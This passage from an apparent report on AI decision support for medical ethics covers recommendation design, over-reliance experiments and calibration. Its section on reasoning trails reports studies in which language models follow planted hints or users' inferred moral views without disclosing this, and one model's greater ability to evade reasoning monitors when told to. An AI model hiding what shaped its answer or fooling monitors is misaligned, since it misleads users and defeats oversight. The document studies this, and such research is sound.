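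Miller thinks that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, which leads them to follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Without a recommendation, the doctor has nothing to follow or reject and controls which options to investigate.

Some of Miller's evidence comes from a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is a good argument for showing people counter-evidence, but a weaker one for withholding the recommendation, since a tool could recommend a diagnosis of melanoma and then list the strongest evidence against it.

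Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person deciding is accountable and has time to explore. He admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that the design will probably take more effort. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) turned the skin-lesion example into a working web tool. They tested only how accurately its models classified images, not whether the tool helped anyone make a diagnosis.

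### Weight of evidence

A program that presents evidence for and against each option needs some way to measure it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a quantity called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the option is correct divided by its probability if one of the alternatives is correct. Suppose that 60 per cent of the low-priced houses in a town are over fifty years old, compared with 20 per cent of the other houses. If a house is over fifty years old, its age then has a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. A negative weight counts against the option, and a weight of zero means the evidence makes no difference.

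The weight is also how much the evidence raises the log odds of the option. If a third of the town's houses are low-priced, the odds that a house is low-priced are 1 to 2 before you know its age and 3 to 2 afterwards, so the probability rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

The program adds up the weights to get a total for each option. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each price range. If old houses also tend to have old kitchens, the sum partly counts the same fact twice.

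When all the options start out equally likely, the program predicts the option with the highest total weight. Anyone who can see the weights for every option can therefore add them up, at least roughly, and work out the recommendation the program is supposed to withhold.

### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people to judge whether twelve houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights for it. Another saw the same weights without the prediction. The third saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction, which is the for-and-against design.

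| | Recommendation with explanation | Explanation alone | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| **Under-reliance** | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| **Brier score** | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| **Minutes for the whole task** | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave that their answer was right and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. The group with evidence for every option took no longer than the other two and did significantly better, though the effect was small.

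The group given only the explanation saw a set of bars without knowing which price they supported. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues had 95 new participants write down the reasons for their answers. People who had only the explanation often gave up on the bars and judged from the features of the house. People with evidence for every option used the evidence more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices were almost equally well supported, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

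For the two groups that never saw a prediction, the over-reliance figures show only how often participants made the same mistake as the hidden model. Some would have made it without any help, but the experiment can't show how many because no group worked unaided. The evidence also came from the model, and when the model was wrong, its evidence usually pointed to the wrong answer. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and every participant chose it, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". It suggests that some participants chose the option with the most evidence listed in its favour, as a tired doctor might do with a list of considerations.

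The result also depends on how often the tool is wrong. By Le and colleagues' formula, over-reliance counts any wrong answer about a house that the model also got wrong, although they describe it in words as giving the same wrong answer. Using the formula, the share of correct answers works out as follows:

| | Recommendation with explanation | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|
| **When the model was right** | 82% | 76% |
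| **When the model was wrong** | 26% | 47% |
| **Overall, with the model right half the time** | 54% | 61% |
| **Overall, if the model were right 90% of the time** | 77% | 73% |

The last row is based on the assumption that people would treat a better model in the same way. If they would, the two designs lead to equally many correct answers when the model is right about 76 per cent of the time, and above that the recommendation leads to more. Withholding a recommendation protects people from the tool's mistakes but also deprives them of some of its good advice, so it makes most sense when the tool is often wrong or its mistakes are particularly harmful.

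### An experiment that found no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the design on another problem and found no benefit. Kornowicz divided 375 participants in Germany into five groups. Each participant read about four people, described by twenty characteristics such as age, education and smoking, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Participants could receive a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

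| Group | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| **Recommendation only** | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| **Evidence for and against, always visible** | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| **Recommendation with evidence** | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| **Evidence for and against, on request** | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, and the model scored 0.178. The last group, which had Miller's design, did worst, but the five groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.154). Each score is an average over only four estimates, so luck played a large part. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the design does harm, only that a benefit isn't guaranteed. People who read the evidence also took about ten to fifteen seconds longer per estimate.

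In the group that had to ask for evidence, 63 per cent opened both sides every time. The rest skipped some of it, as Miller had feared. When participants described how they had reached their estimates, those without help mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the group with Miller's design. Kornowicz suggests that people were leaving some of the thinking to the AI, although someone who has read a summary of the evidence also has less reason to list the characteristics one by one.

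Kornowicz points out that Le and colleagues' participants in the house-price experiment, which did find a benefit, saw some evidence from the start, whereas his had to click for it. That can't fully explain the different results, because the group with evidence always in view didn't do detectably better than the group with no help.

The number of options may matter more. When there are two, evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one, so showing the evidence for both adds little to an ordinary explanation. When there are three price options, showing the evidence for each can reveal that low and medium are almost equally well supported.

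The models also differed in reliability. Kornowicz's would have been correct for 15 of the 20 people in his sample, or 75 per cent, while Le and colleagues' was correct for half the houses. Going by the house-price figures, there would be almost no difference between a recommendation and evidence for every option if the model were 75 per cent accurate. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks and measures were so different, but researchers could test it by repeating either experiment and varying the model's accuracy.

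### How much evidence people require

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Signal detection theory separates two things that a single accuracy figure combines. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well someone can tell one kind of case from the other. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they require before they answer yes. If *H* is the proportion of true cases in which they say yes (hits) and *F* is the proportion of false cases in which they say yes (false alarms), then

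*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Half corresponds to 0, 80 per cent to 0.84 and 20 per cent to −0.84. A person with a positive criterion demands a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a person with a negative one says yes readily.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 incapacitated patients with directives against ventilation and judge whether each patient would accept a week on a ventilator. Half of the patients would.

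| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A** | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 10 patients denied a ventilator they would accept, 10 ventilated against their wishes |
| **Doctor B** | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 | 6 denied, 15 ventilated against their wishes |

The doctors are almost equally accurate, at 80 and 79 per cent, and equally good at distinguishing patients who want ventilation from those who don't. But Doctor B ventilates five more people against their wishes, because he needs less evidence before ventilating.

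Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether a recommendation changes the amount of evidence people require. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of sixteen words. The sets included deliberately misleading words, and the AI was right 70 per cent of the time. There were five groups: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, and the exploration tools alone.

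Overall accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people given only a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those given a recommendation and the exploration tools. It was 0.09 lower for people given the tools without a recommendation, which wasn't a significant difference. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but knowledge made no difference to the criterion.

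Benk and Miller may be too harsh in calling the shift a hidden bias. The baseline criterion in their analysis was 1.16, which is very strict. If it describes a typical participant without AI, people were rejecting many themes that were there, and even the largest shift left them at 0.82, still on the cautious side. A recommendation seems to have made them less overcautious. Whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake is worse, and neither kind has real consequences in a word puzzle.

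The experiment gives good evidence that recommendations lower the criterion in this task, but weaker evidence that withholding them prevents this. The shift with the tools alone was 0.09, which isn't significantly different from zero but may not be significantly different from the shift of 0.19 either.

Participants who had only the exploration tools also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who had only a recommendation. The extra time, roughly 20 seconds, would matter little in a decision about a ventilator but could considerably slow a clerk with hundreds of files to get through.

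### Asking for the person's own view first

A less drastic approach keeps the recommendation but has people commit to an answer before they see it. Miller compares this to Bluster pausing before he speaks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it along with two other ways of slowing people down: a 30-second wait and a button people had to press to see the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

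When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64 per cent of answers if the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and in 48 per cent under the three slower designs. Correct answers to these questions rose from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI got 49 per cent right, so slowing people down removed only part of the harm. Accuracy across all the questions was about the same, at 56 per cent with the immediate designs and 57 per cent with the slower ones. These averages imply that people did roughly five points worse with the slower designs when the AI was right, the same trade-off as in the house-price experiment.

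Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three slower designs, so their experiment doesn't show that giving one's own answer first works better than waiting. People rated the slower designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose an ethics tool by its doctors' ratings might therefore pick one that makes it easy to follow bad advice.

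People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on the full task of finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Committing to an answer first doesn't seem to teach people much either. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each participant answered three different questions that relied on the same fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. They had help only with the second, so comparing their first and third answers showed whether they had learned anything. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the possible improvement, and compared each design with telling people only whether their answer was right.

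| Help with the second question | Learning with this help | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| **Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation** | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| **Explanation without a recommendation** | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's answers while they had the help, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to learning. This result held in a second sample. Participants who were told only that avocados are fatty had to work out which meal this favoured. Those who also saw a recommendation, even after giving their own answer first, could accept or reject it without thinking about the explanation.

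This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Hills's idea of understanding, which includes the ability to handle a similar case with a similar reason. Still, the participants answered the third question within minutes, and recalling a fact about avocados is much easier than recognising that a reason about ventilators also applies to dialysis. The AI was also always right, so the experiment couldn't test over-reliance. One design drew attention to the explanation and the others to the recommended answer, which may explain some of the difference.

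An explanation alone worked well for meals and badly for house prices. Le and colleagues suggest this is because the step from explanation to answer was more obvious with meals. If a reason mentions avocados, you can see which plate it applies to, but a set of unlabelled bars doesn't point to any particular answer. Ethics tools that withhold a recommendation should therefore at least make clear which option each consideration supports.

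Experts can instead rely on AI too little. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who read X-rays before seeing the AI's opinion made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found a more favourable result with 35 trauma clinicians. The clinicians watched twelve simulated emergencies and decided whether each patient needed blood or neurosurgery. In some, a display summarised the patient's condition and highlighted abnormalities. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end, by which time many clinicians had already decided.

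The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no display, a statistically significant improvement. They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and the clinicians did about as well with those as with the correct ones. This suggests that they didn't rely too heavily on the recommendations, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

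Researchers now often ask people for their own answer first simply to measure how much the advice influences them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a person makes a judgement, sees the advice and makes a final decision, and the researchers calculate reliance from the change. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) applies it to advice on pension portfolios, given with and without a rationale. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI sometimes replaces its advice with "No advice available", to test whether this affects how readily people accept its advice later. Such an effect would matter for a chatbot that gives verdicts on easy moral questions and declines the hard ones. If committing to an answer first makes people less likely to follow bad advice, experiments that always require one will underestimate how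 much people rely on AI in ordinary use, when nobody asks for their opinion beforehand.

### What carries over to ethics

Every measure of over-reliance in these experiments depends on knowing when the tool was wrong. Moral questions have no set of correct answers to check against, so nobody can say how often doctors over-rely on moral advice. Sensitivity and the criterion have the same limitation, because counting hits and false alarms also requires knowing the correct answers. These measures work for factual questions within an ethical decision, such as what the patient meant by her refusal.

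When a question has no correct answer, researchers can still measure how far people move towards the advice they receive. If someone who intended to give £20 to charity hears an argument for £60 and gives £40, they have moved halfway, but the figure doesn't show whether they were right to move. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied a similar choice. Its 572 participants included people who decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant and some made it alone. People preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

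That contrasts sharply with the large influence of advice in the footbridge experiment. Real money may make people harder to persuade. But the participants who received advice, unlike those without an adviser, had stated a preference before the conversation, and some may have stuck to their first figure to be consistent.

The method of weighing evidence only partly carries over. Weight of evidence requires probabilities, and there is no meaningful figure for how often patients have signed directives in cases where ventilating them was right. The method could still help work out what the woman with pneumonia meant. Suppose researchers interviewed people who had signed similar directives, and found that 60 per cent of those who would accept a short time on a ventilator had watched a relative decline on one, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Her brother's death would then have a weight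 of about 1.1 in favour of the daughter's account.

But the doctor would still have to decide how much a probable exception should count against a written refusal. Le and colleagues' scheme allows for such judgements by letting the person multiply each weight by a number for its importance. A doctor might give zero to an irrelevant feature, such as hair around a mole. This is a minor correction with house prices, but in an ethical dilemma people may agree on all the evidence and disagree only about those numbers.

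*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that doesn't need probabilities. The program represents considerations as arguments that support or attack one another, gives each an initial weight between 0 and 1, and calculates how strong each option is given all the arguments. Users can challenge any weight or add an argument. This suits moral reasoning better, because one consideration can undermine another instead of outweighing it. The story about the brother, for example, attacks the assumption that the refusal covered every illness.

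The output, however, is a ranking of the options. Yin and colleagues describe it as the system's preferences rather than a final decision, but a tired doctor might not see much difference. Miller warned in the original paper that even showing the probability of each option could make people fixate on the likeliest one. Miller also lists what good decision support should provide, and marks the for-and-against design as offering no help with value, meaning how the options would affect the people involved and how much they would care. That gap matters little in diagnosis, but an ethics tool would have to fill it before it could list any considerations.

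The findings about behaviour probably apply to ethics tools better than the measures do. Doctors are no less likely than people guessing house prices to look for which column is longer, or to leave evidence unopened when they have to ask for it. But most of the participants were laypeople with little at stake, so doctors might read more carefully.

The effect on the criterion may matter more in ethics than it did in the word puzzles, because one kind of mistake denies a patient a treatment she would have wanted and the other forces on her a treatment she refused. Researchers could look for a shift without knowing the right answers, by giving the same cases to doctors who see a recommendation and doctors who see only considerations. If the first group overrode 30 directives in every 100 and the second overrode 20, the hospital could not tell from those figures which group was right, but it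 would know that its choice of display decides how ten patients in every 100 are treated.

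## Tests of reasoning trails and confidence scores

A reasoning trail can help the doctor account for his decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the tool's output. Researchers have tested the faithfulness of trails in some detail, but mostly on questions unrelated to ethics. Confidence scores need to be defined before they can be tested, because a percentage attached to a moral verdict can mean several different things.

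### Reasons taken from the formula behind the verdict

In some systems, a program derives the reasons from the same formula as the verdict, so the reasons can't be inconsistent with the verdict. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library for robots and other artificial agents, works this way. Lindner and Möllney explain it in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* with a trolley case that has one person on each track. If nobody acts, the trolley kills person 1. If a bystander pulls the lever, it kills person 2 instead.

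Someone first has to describe the case as a model. The model contains the two actions (pulling the lever and refraining), the two possible deaths, equations that state what leads to what, and a value for each outcome, here −1 for a death and +1 for a survival. HERA then checks an action against an ethical principle written as a logical formula. The do-no-harm principle permits an action *a* only if this holds for every consequence *c*:

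Bad(*c*) → not Causes(*a*, *c*)

An action causes a consequence if both occur and the consequence wouldn't have occurred without the action. Pulling the lever causes person 2's death, so the principle forbids it. Refraining is a separate variable in the model, and no consequence depends on it. It therefore doesn't count as causing person 1's death, and the principle permits it.

HERA can extract two kinds of reason from this. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. For the ban on pulling the lever, the sufficient reason is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. A necessary reason is a minimal fact without which the verdict would have been different. The ban has two necessary reasons, because the principle would have permitted pulling the lever if the death weren't bad or if pulling the lever didn't cause it.

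One sufficient reason why refraining is permissible is that it causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival. The part about person 2 is unnecessary because person 2's survival isn't bad. HERA can remove it by selecting only necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason. This leaves the explanation that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause person 1's death.

Necessary reasons would give Baum and colleagues much of what they want, because they show where a disagreement could change the outcome. Suppose a system like HERA forbade ventilating the woman with pneumonia, and one necessary reason was that her refusal covered curable infections. The doctor would know that a call to the family physician could reverse the verdict. But some verdicts don't depend on any single fact. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death would be enough to forbid it,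 so changing the facts about one of them would make no difference. The necessary reasons then become either-or statements, which are much harder to use.

A faithful reason can still be a poor one. HERA also has a deontological principle, which permits any action that isn't bad in itself, and under this principle the bystander may pull the lever. Lindner and Möllney point out that many textbooks say deontology forbids this, and that HERA would forbid it too if the modeller gave the act of pulling a negative value. "Pulling the lever is not bad in itself" accurately reports why HERA permits the act, but it only restates a number the modeller entered. For the pneumonia patient, most of the ethical work would be in choosing such numbers.

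Explanations can also be slow to compute. Explaining a verdict under the principle of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from merely foreseen harm, took several minutes on a desktop computer even for this tiny case.

### Planting a hint in the question

A language model writes its reasoning trail as it writes any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, each based on the text so far. The trail can influence the answer because it is part of the text the answer is based on. But the trail may leave out things that influenced the answer, and the answer might have been the same without it.

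Researchers usually can't tell what influenced a model's answer, so they supply an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) on 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly academic ones, in four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
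3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trail in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 that pass step 4. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used the same six types of hint in 2025 and, by Young's account, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The models Young tested averaged 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

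These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young graded the trails in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether a trail showed that the answer depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and counted any trail containing one as acknowledging the hint. Three other language models judged the rest.

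| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| **The model gave this answer before** | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| **A professor favours this answer** | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **Hidden data give this answer** | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader expects this answer** | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| **Someone obtained this answer without permission** | 79.4% | 88.4% |

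The gap in the professor case probably reflects the difference between mentioning an influence and disclosing that it affected the answer. A trail can include the professor's opinion, then give chemical or legal reasons for the same answer, leaving the reader to think those reasons settled it. Someone reviewing the doctor's decision would need the stricter standard, under which the trail must show that the influence affected the answer.

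Differences like this also make it hard to say whether trails have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The lowest rate in the table may also slightly understate how accurate the trails were. Telling a model that it had given an answer before changed its answer in only about 11 per cent of cases. A few of those answers may have changed by chance, and a trail that didn't mention the hint would then have been accurate. Chance can't explain much of the result for the professor's opinion, which changed about a third of the answers.

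Hospitals would also lose most of the evidence of a hint if doctors filed the final answer without the reasoning trail. A cruder keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the trails but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, although there is little reason for a short answer to a multiple-choice question to discuss where a hint came from.

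The problem also appears in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a wrong hint in a medical question led Claude to the wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 74 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Claude's responses mentioned using the hint in about half the cases, and those of the other two almost never did.

Newer models don't necessarily write more revealing trails. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trail and is less likely to include incriminating information. The finding rests largely on tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, so it is better evidence of what Astra can leave out when instructed to than of what it leaves out when answering an ordinary request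 for advice.

### When the hint is the user's own moral view

When a tool is asked about a ventilator, its answer is more likely to be influenced by the user's moral outlook, which it might pick up from the question or from files it can read, than by an answer key slipped into the prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 open-weight models and 5,000 prompts. Each prompt contained a clue to the user's preference on one of five matters, including whether they lean towards utilitarian or deontological ethics. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, Slack messages or browser history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a search the model had supposedly run.

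Gema and colleagues wanted to know how often an answer followed the user's preference while the trail contained no decision to do so. They calculate this as

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trail records the decision)

If half the answers followed the preference, and 60 per cent of their trails recorded the decision to do so, unrecorded adoption would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. In all 15 models, unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a search result than when the same text was in the user's message. In most comparisons, it was also higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

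A hospital tool with access to staff email would combine both conditions. Suppose it found from the doctor's messages that he usually thinks saving a life comes first, and it favoured ventilation for that reason. The trail might discuss the directive and the odds of recovery without mentioning his emails. The doctor and an ethics committee reading the trail would then think the tool's advice was independent of his views.

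Some answers probably matched the user's preference by coincidence, which would explain why their reasoning trails don't mention the clue. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the preference 43 to 58 per cent of the time, so many could have matched it without the clue. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue, but a model that took no firm position once might take one the next time for unrelated reasons. Answers also matched the preference less often when the clue came from a search result. Perhaps the models used those clues less, in which case their trails had less to record.

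One possible remedy is to tell the model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. With this instruction, the gap in unrecorded adoption between search results and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, the smaller gap was hardly an improvement, because it came mainly from an increase in unrecorded adoption from user messages.

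Reading the trail may not help a reviewer much either. Gema and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as a monitor. It read transcripts from eight of the models and rated how far each answer was tailored to the user. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would have rated the tailored one higher 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It achieved most of this accuracy from the context and the answer alone. Reading the trail as well added one or two points when the clue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the clue came from a search. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the trail in every condition.

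### Grading the quality of moral reasoning

A good argument can help the user even if it didn't produce the verdict, so the quality of the reasoning in these trails is worth assessing separately.

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades moral reasoning without assuming a correct conclusion. Its 1,000 dilemmas come from everyday life, professional ethics and situations where an AI acts alone. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). For the pneumonia case, an expert might give +3 to "notes that the patient refused this treatment while competent", +2 to "asks whether she had curable illness in mind" and −3 to "suggests hiding the directive from her family". A language model then checks the reasoning trail against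 these criteria.

To check that the criteria didn't favor one conclusion over another, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within what chance could produce. This suggests that people who disagree about a verdict can still agree on what a decent argument for it has to cover.

On average, the reasoning trails of the 14 models tested met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying the relevant considerations. They scored lowest on explaining how the considerations bear on one another, averaging 48 per cent. Scores there ranged from 27 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65 per cent for the larger Qwen3 model. Scores on mathematics and coding tests didn't predict any of these results. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

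A low score for identifying considerations matters most for a tool that only gives reasons, because the user may never learn what it left out. A recommendation relies on the connections between considerations to justify choosing one option over another, so a low score for connecting them matters more for a tool that recommends decisions.

The scores have several weaknesses as a measure of reasoning. A longer trail has more chances to meet a criterion, and smaller models often beat larger ones of the same family, perhaps because they spelled out more. When *MOREBENCH* corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families where it had lost. For commercial systems such as GPT-5, the trail was usually a generated summary of the model's reasoning, which is also what users tend to see. The benchmark also has no planted hints, so a trail could meet every criterion and still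 omit what decided the answer.

*MOREBENCH* also favours recommendations in its scoring. About 16 per cent of its criteria concern helpful outcomes, which means clarifying the available actions and their consequences. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32 per cent of these, partly because it tended to plan a balanced analysis in its reasoning trails where other models proposed concrete steps. A Socratic assistant might lose marks for doing the same.

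Galatolo and colleagues' scheme for moral assistants includes deriving precepts from values and judging consequences against those precepts. They tested these two steps separately. In one half of the test, a model graded arguments that people had already graded. In the other half, the model wrote its own arguments and a trained classifier graded them.

All 18 models did worse on the first step. The best overall, Qwen 2.5-32B, matched the human graders on 39 per cent of the arguments for precepts and 71 per cent of those about consequences. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the graders chose among five ratings for precepts and only two for consequences. But when the models wrote the arguments and the classifier passed or failed them, Qwen still did worse on precepts, with a pass rate of 70 per cent compared with 97 per cent for consequences. The doctor would most need help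 with the first step. Nearly everyone values autonomy, but the doctor has to decide whether respecting this woman's autonomy means following the words of her directive.

The classifier agreed with people only 75 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Galatolo and colleagues also left out commercial models and reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trail before answering, because their trails read more like a stream of consciousness than an argument. The test therefore assessed the arguments models give when asked for them, but not the trails that many chatbots now display.

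In *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues proposed testing models for moral competence as well as performance. The distinction matters because a model can give acceptable answers for reasons unrelated to what makes them acceptable, such as a dilemma's resemblance to one in its training data. One way to check would be to change a single detail of the case and compare the advice. The advice should change if the family physician's note says that the patient discussed pneumonia, but not if her bed is by the window. This test would work even on a system whose reasoning trail is unfaithful, because it relies only on the advice.

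### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of cases in which the tool is right. In symbols, for every score *s*,

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*

Among all the outputs to which the tool gives 80 per cent, then, 80 per cent should be correct. Suppose researchers tested a program that predicts whether patients would accept a short time on a ventilator, using 200 patients who could still answer for themselves, and got these invented results:

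| Program's score | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 100 | 61 | 61% | 1 point |
| **80%** | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| **95%** | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |

The average error, weighting each gap by the number of predictions, is 6.5 points. The program is overconfident in the predictions a doctor would be most inclined to trust. Its scores are still useful, because predictions with higher scores are right more often. If it gave every prediction a score of 67.5 per cent, its overall success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated on these patients but would not help the doctor decide which predictions to check.

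Filling in the third column requires an answer key, which moral questions don't have. A developer who attaches a percentage to a moral verdict has to either put something else in that column or give the percentage another meaning.

### What "80 per cent confident" could mean

A tool's confidence score might predict agreement with a panel of ethicists. A score of 80 per cent could then mean that the tool matched the panel's verdict in 80 per cent of past cases, or that 80 per cent of the panel would endorse this verdict. Developers can test both, so either could be properly calibrated. But neither shows whether the panel is right, and a doctor would want to know which ethicists were on it.

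**Consistency over repeated runs.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a developer could ask the same question a hundred times and report how often each answer came up. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) show how badly these frequencies can mislead. They gave people and nine language models invented choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the set 60 times. On average, about 17 per cent of people picked the less popular patient. The models departed from their usual choice in only 0.2 to 6 per cent of answers.

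When two patients differed only in having one or two dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one in 92 per cent of its runs. A score based on consistency would have shown 92 per cent confidence in that choice, although most people chose the other patient.

A model that gives the same answer on every run may still change it when the question is presented differently. When Dickerson and colleagues described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 choices, and when they reordered the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference in 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none in either test. For consistency to be informative, a developer would have to vary the wording and order between runs, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did with their Reddit dilemmas.

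**The model's own probability.** A language model calculates a probability for each word it might write next. If it gives "ventilate" 80 per cent and "withhold" 20 per cent, a developer could display the first figure. For one-word answers, this figure is roughly the share of runs that would produce that word, so it has the same weakness as consistency. Once the model has written a three-paragraph reasoning trail in favour of ventilating, the probability of "ventilate" may be close to 100 per cent, even though half of its other runs would have produced arguments for withholding. If the doctor asks the chatbot how sure it is and gets "85%", that figure is more generated text, and only testing could show whether it corresponds to anything.

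A **credence** is a degree of belief, and people who are unsure which moral theory is true can divide their credence among several. Suppose a tool assigns a credence of 0.6 to a theory that puts survival first and 0.4 to one that puts a competent patient's refusal of treatment first. Option A is to ventilate the woman, and option B, the baseline, is to withhold the ventilator.

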